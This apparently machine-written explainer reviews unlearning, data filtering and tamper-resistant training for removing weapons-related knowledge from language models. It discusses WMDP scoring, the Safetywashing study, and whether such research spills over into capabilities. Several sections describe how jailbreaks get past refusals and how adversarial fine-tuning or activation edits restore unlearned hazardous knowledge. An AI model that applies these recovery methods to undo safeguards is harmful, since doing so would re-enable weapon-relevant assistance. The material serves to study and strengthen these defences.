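# Removing Dangerous Abilities from AI Models: Does This Safety Research Avoid Advancing Capabilities?

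## What does it mean to make AI safer by taking abilities away?

Most AI research adds abilities to models, but a smaller body of safety research removes some of them, usually because they could help someone build a biological, chemical or cyber weapon. A capability-reducing intervention is any safety method that removes or restricts something a model can do. There are three main kinds. Pretraining data filtering removes hazardous text from the data a model learns from. Unlearning alters a trained model to remove hazardous knowledge or abilities. Tamper-resistant training makes it hard to restore a removed ability.

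Developers have a practical reason to want such methods. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons. The methods also appeal to people who worry about the pace of AI, because making a model forget virology seems unlikely to make AI more powerful. Whether this work can be sped up without making AI more powerful depends on the details of the methods and on how people use them.

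### How a model gets its abilities

A language model is a large network of simple processing units, and the strengths of the connections between them are its weights. An algorithm, not a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them slightly whenever the model makes a mistake on its training examples. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the examples come from an enormous body of text. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) describes such collections as including all of Wikipedia, thousands of books and numerous websites. Training on this much text exposes a model to a good deal of information about pathogens as well as vaccines.

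Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers use it to turn a pretrained model into an assistant that follows instructions, and companies use it to adapt a model to their own documents. It works just as well for harmful purposes. Someone who fine-tunes a model on virology papers to restore knowledge that the developer removed is doing adversarial fine-tuning.

That kind of attack is easiest on an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, modify and run without supervision. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights on its own servers, where it can screen requests, block answers and withdraw the model. Publishing the weights gives up these controls, and nobody can recall the copies. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) calls later users' freedom to modify the model the defining challenge of open-weight safety.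 *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that defenders have fewer well-studied tools for these models, even though attackers have more ways in. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the best open-weight models only several months behind the leading proprietary ones. A safeguard can survive publication only if it is built into the weights, which is why so much research on taking abilities away concerns open-weight models.

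### One model, three interventions

Suppose a developer wants a model that knows biology but cannot help anyone make a pathogen more dangerous. The model should be able to explain how a cell produces energy and help a student culture yeast, but not explain how to alter an influenza virus so that it spreads more easily between mammals.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, sorted biological knowledge into three bands to decide what to remove from a model. They kept general biology and removed expert-level virology, such as methods for reconstructing viruses. The third band is the hazardous information itself, such as a recipe for smallpox, which the researchers did not want to write down even to test for it. They hypothesized that a model without the expert virology could not help with the recipe either.

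The usual safeguard is to train the model to refuse dangerous requests, which leaves this knowledge in place. A jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around the refusal, can still extract it. Li and colleagues argue that a model without the knowledge is safer because even a successful jailbreak can't extract it.

With pretraining data filtering, the developer of our biology model would use software to remove documents on dangerous virology from the training text, then train on the rest. With unlearning, the developer would train a finished model further until it no longer showed that knowledge. Tamper-resistant training prepares a model for attempts to undo the suppression. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, describe versions in which developers disturb the model's weights or internal activity during training, as an attacker might, and train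 the model to keep the knowledge suppressed anyway. Tamper resistance itself is a property, the amount of adversarial fine-tuning or other modification a safeguard withstands. A filtered model can have it too, and O'Brien and colleagues filtered their data largely to get it.

All of these methods require someone to decide which knowledge of biology is acceptable. Knowledge of software vulnerabilities helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them, so Li and colleagues suggest giving approved users, such as security professionals and virologists, an unrestricted version. A deeper difficulty, according to Barez and colleagues, is that a dangerous ability may come from combining facts that are each harmless, in which case there is no dangerous document to delete.

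### What to forget, what to keep, and how to test it

Researchers write the decision down as two collections of text. The forget set is the material a model should lose, and the retain set is the material on which it should stay as good as before. For biology, Li and colleagues built their forget set from scientific papers and used general text from Wikipedia as the retain set. Unlearning methods then commonly minimize a sum of two terms, in the form that *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) gives:

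total loss = forget loss + λ × retain loss

A loss is a number that training reduces. The forget loss falls as the model gets worse on the forget set, and the retain loss is lower the closer the model stays to its original behavior on the retain set. The factor λ sets how much the retain loss counts relative to the forget loss. A high value protects knowledge of ordinary biology but may leave some dangerous virology in the model, and a low value does the opposite.

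Unlearning has an older, stricter meaning, and Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the word for it. On their definition, the forget set is an exact subset of the original training data, the retain set is the rest, and unlearning succeeds when the resulting model is approximately indistinguishable from one trained from scratch on the retain set alone. Most safety work does not meet this standard or try to. For example, a rule that a model should not explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous does not correspond exactly to any list of training documents. Safety researchers mostly use the word more loosely, to mean changing a trained model so that it no longer shows certain knowledge.

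Researchers usually test whether a model still has dangerous knowledge with WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which Li and colleagues released with their paper. It contains 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity and cost more than $200,000 to develop. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%, which is the score developers aim for when they try to remove the knowledge. The questions cover precursors to dangerous knowledge, closely related topics and components of it, but not the dangerous knowledge itself. A low score suggests that a model lacks what a weapon-maker would need. A high score is harder to interpret, since a model may know the facts and still be unable to combine them into a working plan.

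A model that had lost all its knowledge would also score 25% on WMDP. Researchers therefore pair WMDP with a test of general knowledge, most often MMLU, which Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in 2020. MMLU also has four options per question and covers 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would get about 90% right, and the largest model they tested got 43.9%.

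Li and colleagues used both tests to compare unlearning methods. One small model began at 65.5% on the WMDP biology questions and 58.5% on MMLU. Their method lowered these scores to 29.3% and 57.0%, close to what a developer would want. A rival method lowered them to 59.5% and 45.2%, so it destroyed more general knowledge than hazardous knowledge.

Both scores can mislead. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the WMDP biology questions right, so a model can beat chance without knowing any virology. They dropped the questions that other models could guess from the options alone. MMLU is an average over 57 subjects, so it can hide a large drop in one of them. The method that lowered the overall score of Li and colleagues' model by only 1.5 points also removed much of its knowledge of introductory virology, which the developer in our example would have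 liked to keep.

### Hidden or gone

A model may fail the WMDP questions because the knowledge has been removed and can't be recovered, or because it is suppressed but still in the weights. The answers look the same in both cases, so *Suppression or Deletion* (Jang and Lee, 2026) argues that tests of a model's output cannot distinguish them and that researchers have to examine its internal activity. Yoon and colleagues accordingly class WMDP as a measure of suppression.

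The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes a middle level between suppression and removal, at which the knowledge is weaker but not entirely gone, and ties each level to the attacker it would stop. Suppression works against someone who can only type ordinary prompts, but only true removal would stop someone who has the weights. So a company with a closed model might reasonably settle for suppression plus monitoring, while a company that publishes its weights cannot. Filtering seeks the same result as removal by trying to produce a model that never had the knowledge.

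### Differential progress

The case for this research as a clean kind of safety work rests on an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*. Bostrom thought it probably impossible to stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential. What people can influence is how fast different technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. He therefore proposed "differential technological development": slow the dangerous technologies and hasten the beneficial ones, above all those that protect against the others. In biotechnology this meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. An advance that helped attack and defence equally counted as neutral. (Bostrom put superintelligence on the list of things to hasten, because it could help with other risks. Many people who use his idea today would not.)

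Differential progress is the wider concept. The EA Forum's *Differential progress* entry defines it as hastening progress that reduces risk and delaying progress that increases risk, whether or not the progress is technological. In AI safety research, it means progress that improves safety more than it advances general capabilities.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) quotes an objection that predates this idea. The mathematician John von Neumann wrote in 1955 that the parts of technology are too intertwined to inhibit only the obnoxious ones, and that any division into useful and harmful subjects "would probably diffuse into nothing in a decade." More recently, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about plans to rely on faster defensive technology, because the defences would have to work in every domain where a weapon of mass destruction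 is possible. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* still applies the idea to AI itself, and recommends restricting the most dangerous capabilities, such as the automation of AI research, while subsidizing helpful ones such as forecasting.

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, turned the idea into a test for individual safety projects. They observed that a researcher can improve a safety score by making the model safer or by making it better at everything. For example, training a model on human preferences may make it smarter, because users prefer smarter models. Hendrycks and Mazeika call such gains "capabilities externalities" and ask researchers to measure them alongside safety. Following this suggestion, a later study checked which safety benchmarks merely rise with general ability. A method that lowers a model's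 WMDP score without changing its MMLU score looks very good on this test.

### Three routes of spillover

However, the test covers only part of what can go wrong. Spillover is the contribution that safety research makes to AI capabilities, intended or not, and it can happen in at least three ways.

In the model route, the treated model itself becomes more capable, and this is the route that MMLU can detect. Even a method that removes abilities could have this effect. For example, a filter might throw out poor text along with dangerous text and so leave better training data.

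The method itself can advance capabilities if someone reuses it. Software that can find advanced virology in a huge collection of text can also find it for a developer who wants more of it. A technique for finding where a model stores a fact could help someone insert a fact. Testing the treated model won't detect this kind of gain, because it appears later in a different model. Hendrycks and Mazeika ask researchers to check whether their method *can be used* to increase general capabilities, which is a broader question than whether it did so in the experiment.

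The decision route works through other people's choices. A company that trusts its tamper-resistant training may publish weights it would otherwise have kept private. Hendrycks and Mazeika discuss the related worry that safety work creates a false sense of security and leads to earlier deployment. In 2022 they thought this worry was premature because many companies had no credible safety effort, but they told the field to watch for the problem. The Singapore Consensus treats safer open-weight models as a way to gain the benefits of openness as well as reduce its risks, so some people may see wider release as the purpose of the work rather than as spillover.

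### Why automation raises the stakes

AI systems now do some of the work of AI research, and developers are aiming for automated research agents that propose, run and evaluate experiments with little human help. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that many copies of such a system could work in parallel and around the clock, as far as computing power allows. This would speed up both safety and capabilities research, but they suggest that safety may lag because it is harder to measure.

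Research on taking abilities away looks like an exception because it has two convenient measures, a dangerous-ability score to lower and a general-ability score to hold steady. But removing an ability and suppressing it earn the same scores, so optimizing those scores does not lead an agent to choose removal over suppression.

Automation also multiplies any spillover into capabilities. If each project does ten times as much for safety as for capabilities, using agents to run a hundred times as many projects keeps the ratio at ten to one but makes the total contribution to capabilities a hundred times larger. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the extra capability does, not just on the ratio. An agenda with almost no spillover would be much safer to automate than one that merely helps safety more than capabilities.

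The speed may harm the decision route most. Chan and colleagues note that human institutions may not speed up with AI progress. Agents could produce new claims of tamper resistance in days, but the people deciding whether to trust those claims and publish a model's weights would still need time to check.

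## Why might this work advance safety without advancing capabilities?

Unlearning research, which removes abilities from models, is arguably safer to automate than most safety research. Most safety methods try to produce a model that people would prefer to use, and people prefer capable models. Unlearning produces a model that can do less than the original, so a company that simply wanted the most powerful model would keep the original.

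Expert-level virology is also a tiny part of what a language model knows, and few customers need it. If a team found a much better way to remove this knowledge, a competitor building a coding assistant or a tutor would gain nothing from the resulting model.

The loss that unlearning minimizes also doesn't reward a model for getting better at ordinary biology, because the retain term only penalizes departures from the model's original behavior. An automated research agent that spent a year reducing this loss would still be aiming, at best, for the general ability the model started with.

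This argument applies less well to filtering. A developer who filters the pretraining data trains a new model, so there is no original model for it to stay close to. The natural comparison is with a model trained on the unfiltered data, and nothing in the method prevents the filtered model from performing better.

### The *Safetywashing* study

The main quantitative support for the claim comes from *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), whose title means misrepresenting capability gains as safety progress. Hendrycks and Mazeika, who had asked researchers to measure capabilities externalities, co-wrote the paper with several people who had helped create WMDP. *Safetywashing* examines whether a developer could get a better score on each of several dozen safety tests just by building a more capable model.

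The researchers first needed a single number for how capable a model is. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks, including MMLU, the medical exam MedQA, and tests of mathematics and common sense. They put the scores in a table, the benchmark matrix *B*, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They then rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark would count for more because its scores were more spread out.

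They then applied principal component analysis, a standard technique that looks for the weighted combination of columns along which the rows differ most. The weights form the first principal component, PC₁, and a model's capabilities score is the weighted sum of its results:

capabilities score of model *i* = (*B* · PC₁)ᵢ

The scores ran from −7.56 for the smallest model, a version of Qwen-1.5, to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B, and are meaningful only relative to each other. This one component accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the table, so a model that does well on one of these tests tends to do well on the rest, and it's reasonable to treat general capability as roughly one quantity.

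Finally, Ren and colleagues scored the same models on each safety benchmark, with higher scores always meaning safer models, and calculated the Spearman correlation with the capabilities score. Spearman correlation compares rankings, and is 100% if the two scores put the models in the same order, −100% if they put them in opposite orders, and near zero if the orders are unrelated. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low.

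Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capabilities. MT-Bench grades how well a model holds a conversation, and researchers have used it to measure alignment with human preferences. Its correlation with capabilities was 78.7%. The correlation for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, was 77.7%. Researchers use GPQA to study how people might supervise an AI that knows more than they do, but a model can score higher on it just by knowing more science.

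WMDP scores, by contrast, were negatively correlated with general capabilities after Ren and colleagues inverted them so that a model scored higher by getting more questions wrong. The correlations were −87.5% for biology, −81.1% for chemistry and −86.0% for cybersecurity. They were stronger among 27 base models, which have been through pretraining but not the later training that makes an assistant, ranging from −88.4% to −92.5%. The results were similar for training compute, with chat models trained using more computing power answering more questions correctly in all three subjects.

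This supports part of the claim. A company can't announce a larger model and present its inverted WMDP score as an advance in safety, because a larger model will normally do worse. Inverted WMDP prevents this without requiring researchers to agree to compare methods only on the same underlying model. Ren and colleagues point out that such agreements could in principle prevent safetywashing on other benchmarks, but they are skeptical of them. For example, early metrics for how well image classifiers handle corrupted pictures controlled for general ability, but later work drifted away from those metrics.

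The result also helps explain why this work is worth doing. Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to skip problems that larger models will solve anyway and focus on those that will remain or get worse. By this standard, hazardous knowledge is an excellent problem to work on.

### Does the pattern hold for newer models?

The 26 chat models are now old, and many come from the same families. Eight are different sizes of Qwen-1.5 and five are versions of Llama. Models from one family share data and training methods, so they provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated models would.

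The closest thing to a replication is *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), which tested 53 models from 31 families on 56 benchmarks. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior correlated more strongly with capability tests than with one another. This held for models released before October 2024 and for those released after, so the general finding that many safety tests partly measure capability seems secure. However, hazardous knowledge was not one of the seven safety categories, so the paper has no new figure to compare with the −87.5%.

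Recent reports from developers at least show that newer models contain plenty of this knowledge. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives WMDP scores for four open models, ranging from 78.1% to 86.4% in biology and from 64.6% to 76.5% in chemistry. In *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the chemistry scores range from 58.6% to 78.2%. All four open models scored higher in biology than the small model on which Li and colleagues tried their unlearning method, which scored 65.5% before unlearning. The two best biology scores differ by only 0.1 points, far less than the margin of error, which suggests that WMDP may be getting too easy to separate the strongest models. If so, its correlation with capability will weaken for a reason unrelated to safety.

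Four models are too few for a reliable correlation, and even nine can give a misleading one. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) studied R-Judge, a test that asks a model whether an AI agent's recorded actions were unsafe. In their first nine models, the share of harmless records that a model correctly identified had a correlation of 0.85 with MMLU scores. When they expanded the group to 20 models, the correlation fell to 0.16. The WMDP result is better supported because Ren and colleagues found it in two larger groups of models and in all three subjects, but it would still be worth repeating the analysis on current models.

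### The direction of the metric

The inference would have a problem even if the result replicated perfectly. Ren and colleagues scored WMDP so that models with less knowledge do better, and capable models tend to have more. They write that the topic "obviously has a negative correlation with capabilities", so they skip the informal arguments for and against it that they give for most other topics.

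The same thing would happen with any test of knowledge. If *A* is a model's accuracy on a test and *C* is its capabilities score, then

correlation(*C*, 1 − *A*) = −correlation(*C*, *A*)

because subtracting every accuracy from 1 reverses the ranking and changes nothing else. Ren and colleagues report correlations for several ordinary knowledge tests, so it is easy to work out what each would look like as a "safety benchmark" on which ignorance wins.

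| Test | Correlation if knowing more is better | Correlation if knowing less is better |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical exam) | +89.7% | −89.7% |
| WMDP biology | +87.5% | −87.5% |
| WMDP cybersecurity | +86.0% | −86.0% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | +83.2% | −83.2% |
| WMDP chemistry | +81.1% | −81.1% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | +77.7% | −77.7% |

Judged by this correlation, a medical exam with its score inverted would look slightly better than WMDP biology. MedQA and MMLU have a small advantage because they are among the 12 tests that make up the capabilities score. GPQA is not one of them, yet it comes within four points of WMDP chemistry. Nobody would call a model safe because it failed a medical exam. WMDP counts as a safety test because of the argument that the knowledge in it is dangerous, and the correlation does not strengthen that argument.

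Ren and colleagues also tested what models are willing to do, using a collection of harmful requests called HarmBench, and counted how often each model failed to comply. For direct requests about biological and chemical harm, the correlation between this count and capability among chat models was only −9.3%. So the very strong negative correlations are specific to tests of knowledge, not to the subject of weapons.

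The choice of score can matter as much as the choice of test. On R-Judge, Wang and colleagues found that one common measure of accuracy had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, while the share of harmless records that a model recognized had a correlation of 0.16. They also found that a program answering "unsafe" every time would beat five of the 21 models on the benchmark's headline score. Inverted WMDP has a similar weakness when researchers use it without MMLU, because a developer could pass off a weak model as safe, although they couldn't do so with a strong model.

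Two further findings suggest that part of the correlation comes from things other than hazardous knowledge. Desai and colleagues found that, for tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared question format predicted agreement between two benchmarks better than a shared subject did. WMDP and MMLU have the same four-option format. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities with 3,773 questions on chemistry and biology, reports that a good score on the whole set overstates what a model knows about actual hazards. Claude 3 Haiku scored 16.8 points lower on a subset of 138 questions about enabling knowledge than it did overall, so a broad test of dangerous science partly measures general scientific knowledge.

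The larger problem is that a correlation across models does not test a claim about methods. The 26 chat models were ordinary published ones, such as Llama-3 and Falcon. Nobody had applied unlearning to them and compared the results with the originals, so the data contain no example of the method that is supposed to improve safety without advancing capabilities.

Among ordinary models, hazardous knowledge and general ability rise together. This correlation is a useful baseline because a method that reduces hazardous knowledge without changing general ability does something ordinary development does not. Li and colleagues' unlearning method came close to this. Their comparison of the model before and after unlearning is much better evidence that it gained no capability than any correlation across models could be.

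A model's scores are still evidence about only that model. They would not change if another team later reused the method to build a more capable one. A negative correlation rules out one way of misrepresenting capability research as safety research, but it does not show whether the techniques developed to lower a WMDP score are useful for something else.

### How much should spillover count?

All this assumes that spillover is worth avoiding. Safety researchers are usually advised to pay attention to their work's side effects on capabilities, for example in the AI Safety Book's *Safety and General Capabilities*. Some people in the field think this is a poor way to choose what to work on.

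The disagreement is unusually explicit in the comments under *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong from soon after the release of ChatGPT. One commenter argued that a project producing ten units of safety and one unit of capability is better than a project producing one unit of safety and none of capability, if the units take similar amounts of labor. The commenter's rule for comparing projects was roughly

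value = safety progress − *X* × acceleration of AI

where *X* is how bad a unit of acceleration is relative to how good a unit of safety is. The first project is worth 10 − *X* and the second is worth 1, so the first wins whenever *X* is less than 9.

The same commenter estimated that if 10% of AI researchers worked on safety without worrying about spillover, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. Even 10% more people working directly on capabilities would speed it up by only about 3%, because researchers crowd onto the same ideas and progress depends heavily on computing power. Safety researchers should have a smaller effect, since they aren't trying to speed up progress. If these figures are right, a safety field that refused to work on anything useful would give up realistic approaches to safety for a very small delay.

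Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), makes a related point in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He worries that if the safety community deliberately avoided every problem whose solution would make AI systems more useful, and perhaps avoided engineering altogether, it would lack the practical skill to implement its own proposals when the time came.

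Another commenter in the LessWrong thread agreed that the balance of safety against capabilities is what ultimately matters, but disagreed that researchers should choose projects by estimating it. The commenter argued that researchers' estimates are uncertain, that they have strong incentives to build powerful models, and that they are good at persuading themselves their preferred projects are safe. A rule that projects must measurably avoid capability gains is harder to interpret in one's own favor. As evidence of this danger, the commenter cited the human-feedback research behind ChatGPT, which in their view had led to the product's earlier release and drawn billions of dollars into the AI race. The first commenter blamed the way OpenAI had released ChatGPT rather than the research.

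They also disagreed about what counts as a capability. The second commenter meant general abilities, such as accuracy on standard tests. The first pointed out that unreliability keeps companies from using AI in many products, so work that makes models more robust makes them more valuable even if it doesn't make them smarter. On this broader view, even removing knowledge alone could advance capabilities somewhat, since a model that can't help with weapons may be easier to sell.

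The figures in the thread are guesses, and the commenter who gave them called the argument rough. But if the first commenter is right, an unlearning project is valuable mainly for the risk it removes, and low spillover is a small bonus. Researchers would then do better to work on a slightly less clean method that works than on a perfectly clean one that an attacker can undo in an afternoon. The second commenter's rule is more favorable to research on removing abilities, because a team can at least check the treated model's scores, although those scores do not cover later uses of the team's method.

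The estimate of less than 1% assumes that safety researchers are a small minority. That was true partly because skilled people are scarce, but automation could change it. A company with automated research agents could assign as many of them to safety as its computing power allowed, and it would be most willing to do so for work it believed would not advance capabilities. Suppose the agents did as much safety research as the total amount of research today's AI researchers do. That would be ten times the amount in the commenter's example, and if spillover grew in proportion, it would speed up progress by as much as 10%.

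Agents could also change how much of the potential spillover occurs. A human team that develops a good way of removing virology knowledge from a model usually moves on to the next safety problem, and a capabilities researcher who could have used the method may never read about it. An agent with access to a company's whole research record could notice that use the same day. This could happen without the person who set the agents to work on safety intending it or knowing about it.

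Other effects of automation could limit how much safety research contributes to capabilities. Agents need computing power to run their experiments, so the shortage that limited the effect of extra human researchers would limit them too, and ten times the research would probably bring less than ten times the spillover. The same agents could also work on capabilities directly. In the same thread, a commenter predicted that AI would gradually complement and replace human labor in research and development, with acceleration either way. If capabilities research speeds up as much as safety research does, the share of progress that comes from safety work could stay as small as the first commenter thought. That share would grow if a company restricted its agents' work on capabilities but let them do safety research freely because it believed that research was harmless.

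## How does unlearning work, and does it remove knowledge or hide it?

Unlearning is a form of training, and there is usually more than one way to change a model's weights so that it stops giving an answer. Some of these changes leave the knowledge in place. This matters because the argument that unlearning improves safety without advancing capabilities assumes that it removes something from the model. Four methods account for much of the research, and their loss functions help explain why the knowledge so often comes back.

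### Training in reverse

A language model learns a text by coming to treat it as more probable. If *p* is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer to a question, ordinary training lowers the prediction loss −log *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1 and grows as *p* shrinks. Gradient ascent, the simplest unlearning method, goes in the opposite direction on the forget set:

gradient ascent loss = average of log *p* over the forget set

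This loss has no lower limit. Cutting *p* from 0.5 to 0.05 lowers it by 2.3, and going from 0.05 to 0.005 lowers it by another 2.3, even though the model already rarely gives the answer. Training therefore pushes just as hard to lower *p* on examples the model has already forgotten, and this damages weights that other knowledge depends on. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found that gradient ascent soon destroyed the model's general ability and left it producing gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse.

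Gradient difference adds a term for the retain set:

gradient difference loss = average of log *p* over the forget set + λ × average of −log *p* over the retain set

The second term is ordinary training on ordinary text. It limits the damage to the model's other abilities, but it also weakens one argument that unlearning doesn't advance capabilities. A retain term that penalizes any departure from the original model doesn't reward improvement. This one does, because the loss falls whenever the model gets better at predicting the retain set. The formula allows a large gain, but one is unlikely because the amount of training is tiny compared with pretraining.

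Negative preference optimization (NPO) deals with collapse by changing the forget term. It compares *p* with *p*₀, the probability that the original model gave to the same answer:

NPO loss = average over the forget set of (2/β) × log(1 + (*p*/*p*₀)^β)

This loss can't fall below zero, and it flattens out as *p* becomes small. The setting β controls how soon that happens, and as β approaches zero, NPO behaves like gradient ascent. The table tracks one answer that the original model gave with probability 0.5, with β set to 1. The last two columns show how strongly the example still affects the weights.

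| Probability of the answer now | Gradient ascent loss | NPO loss | Push under gradient ascent | Push under NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.69 | 1.39 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.05 | −3.00 | 0.19 | 1 | 0.18 |
| 0.005 | −5.30 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.02 |

Zhang and colleagues tested NPO on TOFU, a collection of questions and answers about 200 fictional authors. They first taught a model about all the authors and then tried to make it forget some of them. When the target was 10% of the data, NPO with a retain term was the only method that made the model forget a meaningful amount while keeping most of its general ability.

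NPO is a simplified form of direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way to train assistants on pairs of better and worse answers. NPO drops the better answer from each pair. Gradient ascent reverses gradient descent, an even older training method. Neither NPO nor gradient ascent seems to have given capabilities researchers a tool they lacked.

### Scrambling the internal state

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the model's internal activity instead of its answers. As a model reads, each of its layers represents the text as a long list of numbers, the internal state. RMU picks one layer and a random direction *u*, and trains the model so that hazardous text produces a state far out in that direction while other text produces the same state as before:

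RMU loss = average over the forget set of ‖*h* − *c* × *u*‖² + λ × average over the retain set of ‖*h* − *h*₀‖²

Here *h* is the current state, *h*₀ is the original model's state on the same text, *c* sets how far out the target lies, and ‖ ‖² is squared distance. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) argues mathematically that steering the state toward the target lowers the model's confidence in its next words, which would explain why RMU models respond to hazardous questions with wrong answers or nonsense. The paper also found that training fails to converge when the state is larger than *c*, which makes RMU less effective in middle and later layers. Its variant of RMU adjusts *c* to the size of the state.

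Li and colleagues, who built WMDP, also developed RMU. In another version, called CUT, they steered the model along a meaningful direction instead of a random one. This direction was the difference between the model's internal states when prompted with "You are a novice at" and "You are an expert at" a hazardous subject. They found that updating three layers was enough. This saves memory, but it also gives reason to suspect that knowledge survives, since every other layer keeps its original weights.

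A developer could also use the forget term to add a behavior. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) replaced RMU's random vector with one that represents truthfulness. The resulting models unlearned hazardous knowledge and also scored higher on a truthfulness test. That side effect is probably welcome, but it shows that the forget term is a general way to train a model to enter a chosen internal state when it processes a chosen kind of text.

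### The price of forgetting

All of these methods damage some knowledge that the developer wants to keep, because a model uses many of the same weights for dangerous virology and ordinary biology. A toy version of RMU shows how this works. Suppose that a change of *w* in one weight moves the model's internal state by *w* on dangerous virology and by *s* × *w* on ordinary biology, where *s* measures how much the two subjects share. The developer wants to move the first state by 10 and the second not at all:

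total loss = (*w* − 10)² + λ × (*s* × *w*)²

This is lowest when *w* = 10 / (1 + λ*s*²).

| Overlap *s* | Retain weight λ | Movement on dangerous virology (goal 10) | Movement on ordinary biology (goal 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 9.9 | 1.0 |

When the subjects overlap completely, adjusting λ reduces one kind of failure only by increasing the other. Reducing the overlap improves both results, so researchers gain more by finding weights that matter mainly for the hazardous subject than by tuning λ.

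Real models show the same tension. When Li and colleagues applied their method to a larger model, Yi-34B, its WMDP biology score fell from 76.3% to 30.9%, but its MMLU score also fell from 72.9% to 69.0%. They had collected ordinary biology text as a retain set, but unlearning worked better with Wikipedia text, since material too similar to the forget set could reteach the model what it had just unlearned. With Wikipedia text, little in the training loss protected introductory virology, and the smaller model forgot most of it. They did not try to unlearn chemistry, because they were unsure that the benefit would justify the harm to general ability.

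A heavier retain term doesn't always mean less forgetting. On TOFU, Zhang and colleagues found that raising its weight from 0 to 2 improved both general ability and forgetting, but raising it further to 5 made forgetting worse. They measured forgetting by how closely the model resembled one that had never seen TOFU's fictional authors. Such a model would answer in fluent sentences but get the facts wrong, and the retain term probably helped by keeping the sentences fluent.

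### How much comes back

Li and colleagues found some evidence that the knowledge was gone. They trained simple classifiers to read the answers to WMDP questions from the treated model's internal state, and the classifiers did only slightly better than chance. They also ran an automated search for jailbreaks, which succeeded against the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps but still produced gibberish from the treated model after 2,500. However, they tried the search on only one biology question and one cybersecurity question.

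Later in 2024, stronger tests led to a different conclusion. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) compared RMU and NPO with refusal training using DPO. All three methods reduced the same small model's accuracy on WMDP biology to close to chance. The researchers then tried to recover the knowledge, mostly with methods that could not have taught it to the model.

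| | Untreated model | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology before any attack | 64.4% | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| After fine-tuning on five forget-set examples | | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
| After altering internal activity, with no change to the weights | | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| MMLU before any attack | 58.1% | 57.1% | 52.1% | 49.7% |

Five examples cannot teach a model the answers to most of 1,273 biology questions, and altering its activity without changing its weights cannot add knowledge that the weights lack. Even ten examples from the retain set, which by definition contains no hazardous material, brought the RMU model back to 61.6%. RMU had been the leading method for unlearning hazardous knowledge, but in these tests it was easier to undo than refusal training, the safeguard it was meant to improve on. NPO resisted recovery better than refusal training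 and preserved more of the model's MMLU score, although that score still fell by six points.

Any test based on retraining is open to the objection that the model may be learning the material again rather than recovering it. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) describes an experiment designed to rule this out. Under the paper's strict standard, a method has removed the fact that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 only if it leaves the same weights it would have left had the correct year been 1949.

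To approximate this standard, they collected facts that give no help in guessing one another, such as the years of unrelated events. After a model had unlearned all of the facts, they retrained it on 628 of them and tested it on 157 others. A model that had lost the information would have had to guess. They tried several learning rates, kept the one that recovered most, and calculated

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

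both on the 157 held-out facts. For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for gradient difference, RMU and a third method that trains the model on wrong answers. This covers only cases in which unlearning had reduced accuracy on the retained material by no more than 5%, as a useful product would require. The rate overstates recovery somewhat, because guessing earns points too. If the original model gets 60% of four-option questions right, a model that knows nothing still gets 25%, a recovery rate of 42%. But 88% is far above that.

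Deeb and Roger also taught a model made-up birthdays before trying to remove them. Their results suggest that unlearning may look more robust when tested on facts taught this way than it is for knowledge from pretraining. TOFU's facts about invented authors are also taught this way, so NPO's success on them is weaker evidence that it can remove knowledge of virology, which a model learns during pretraining.

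### Why training builds suppressors

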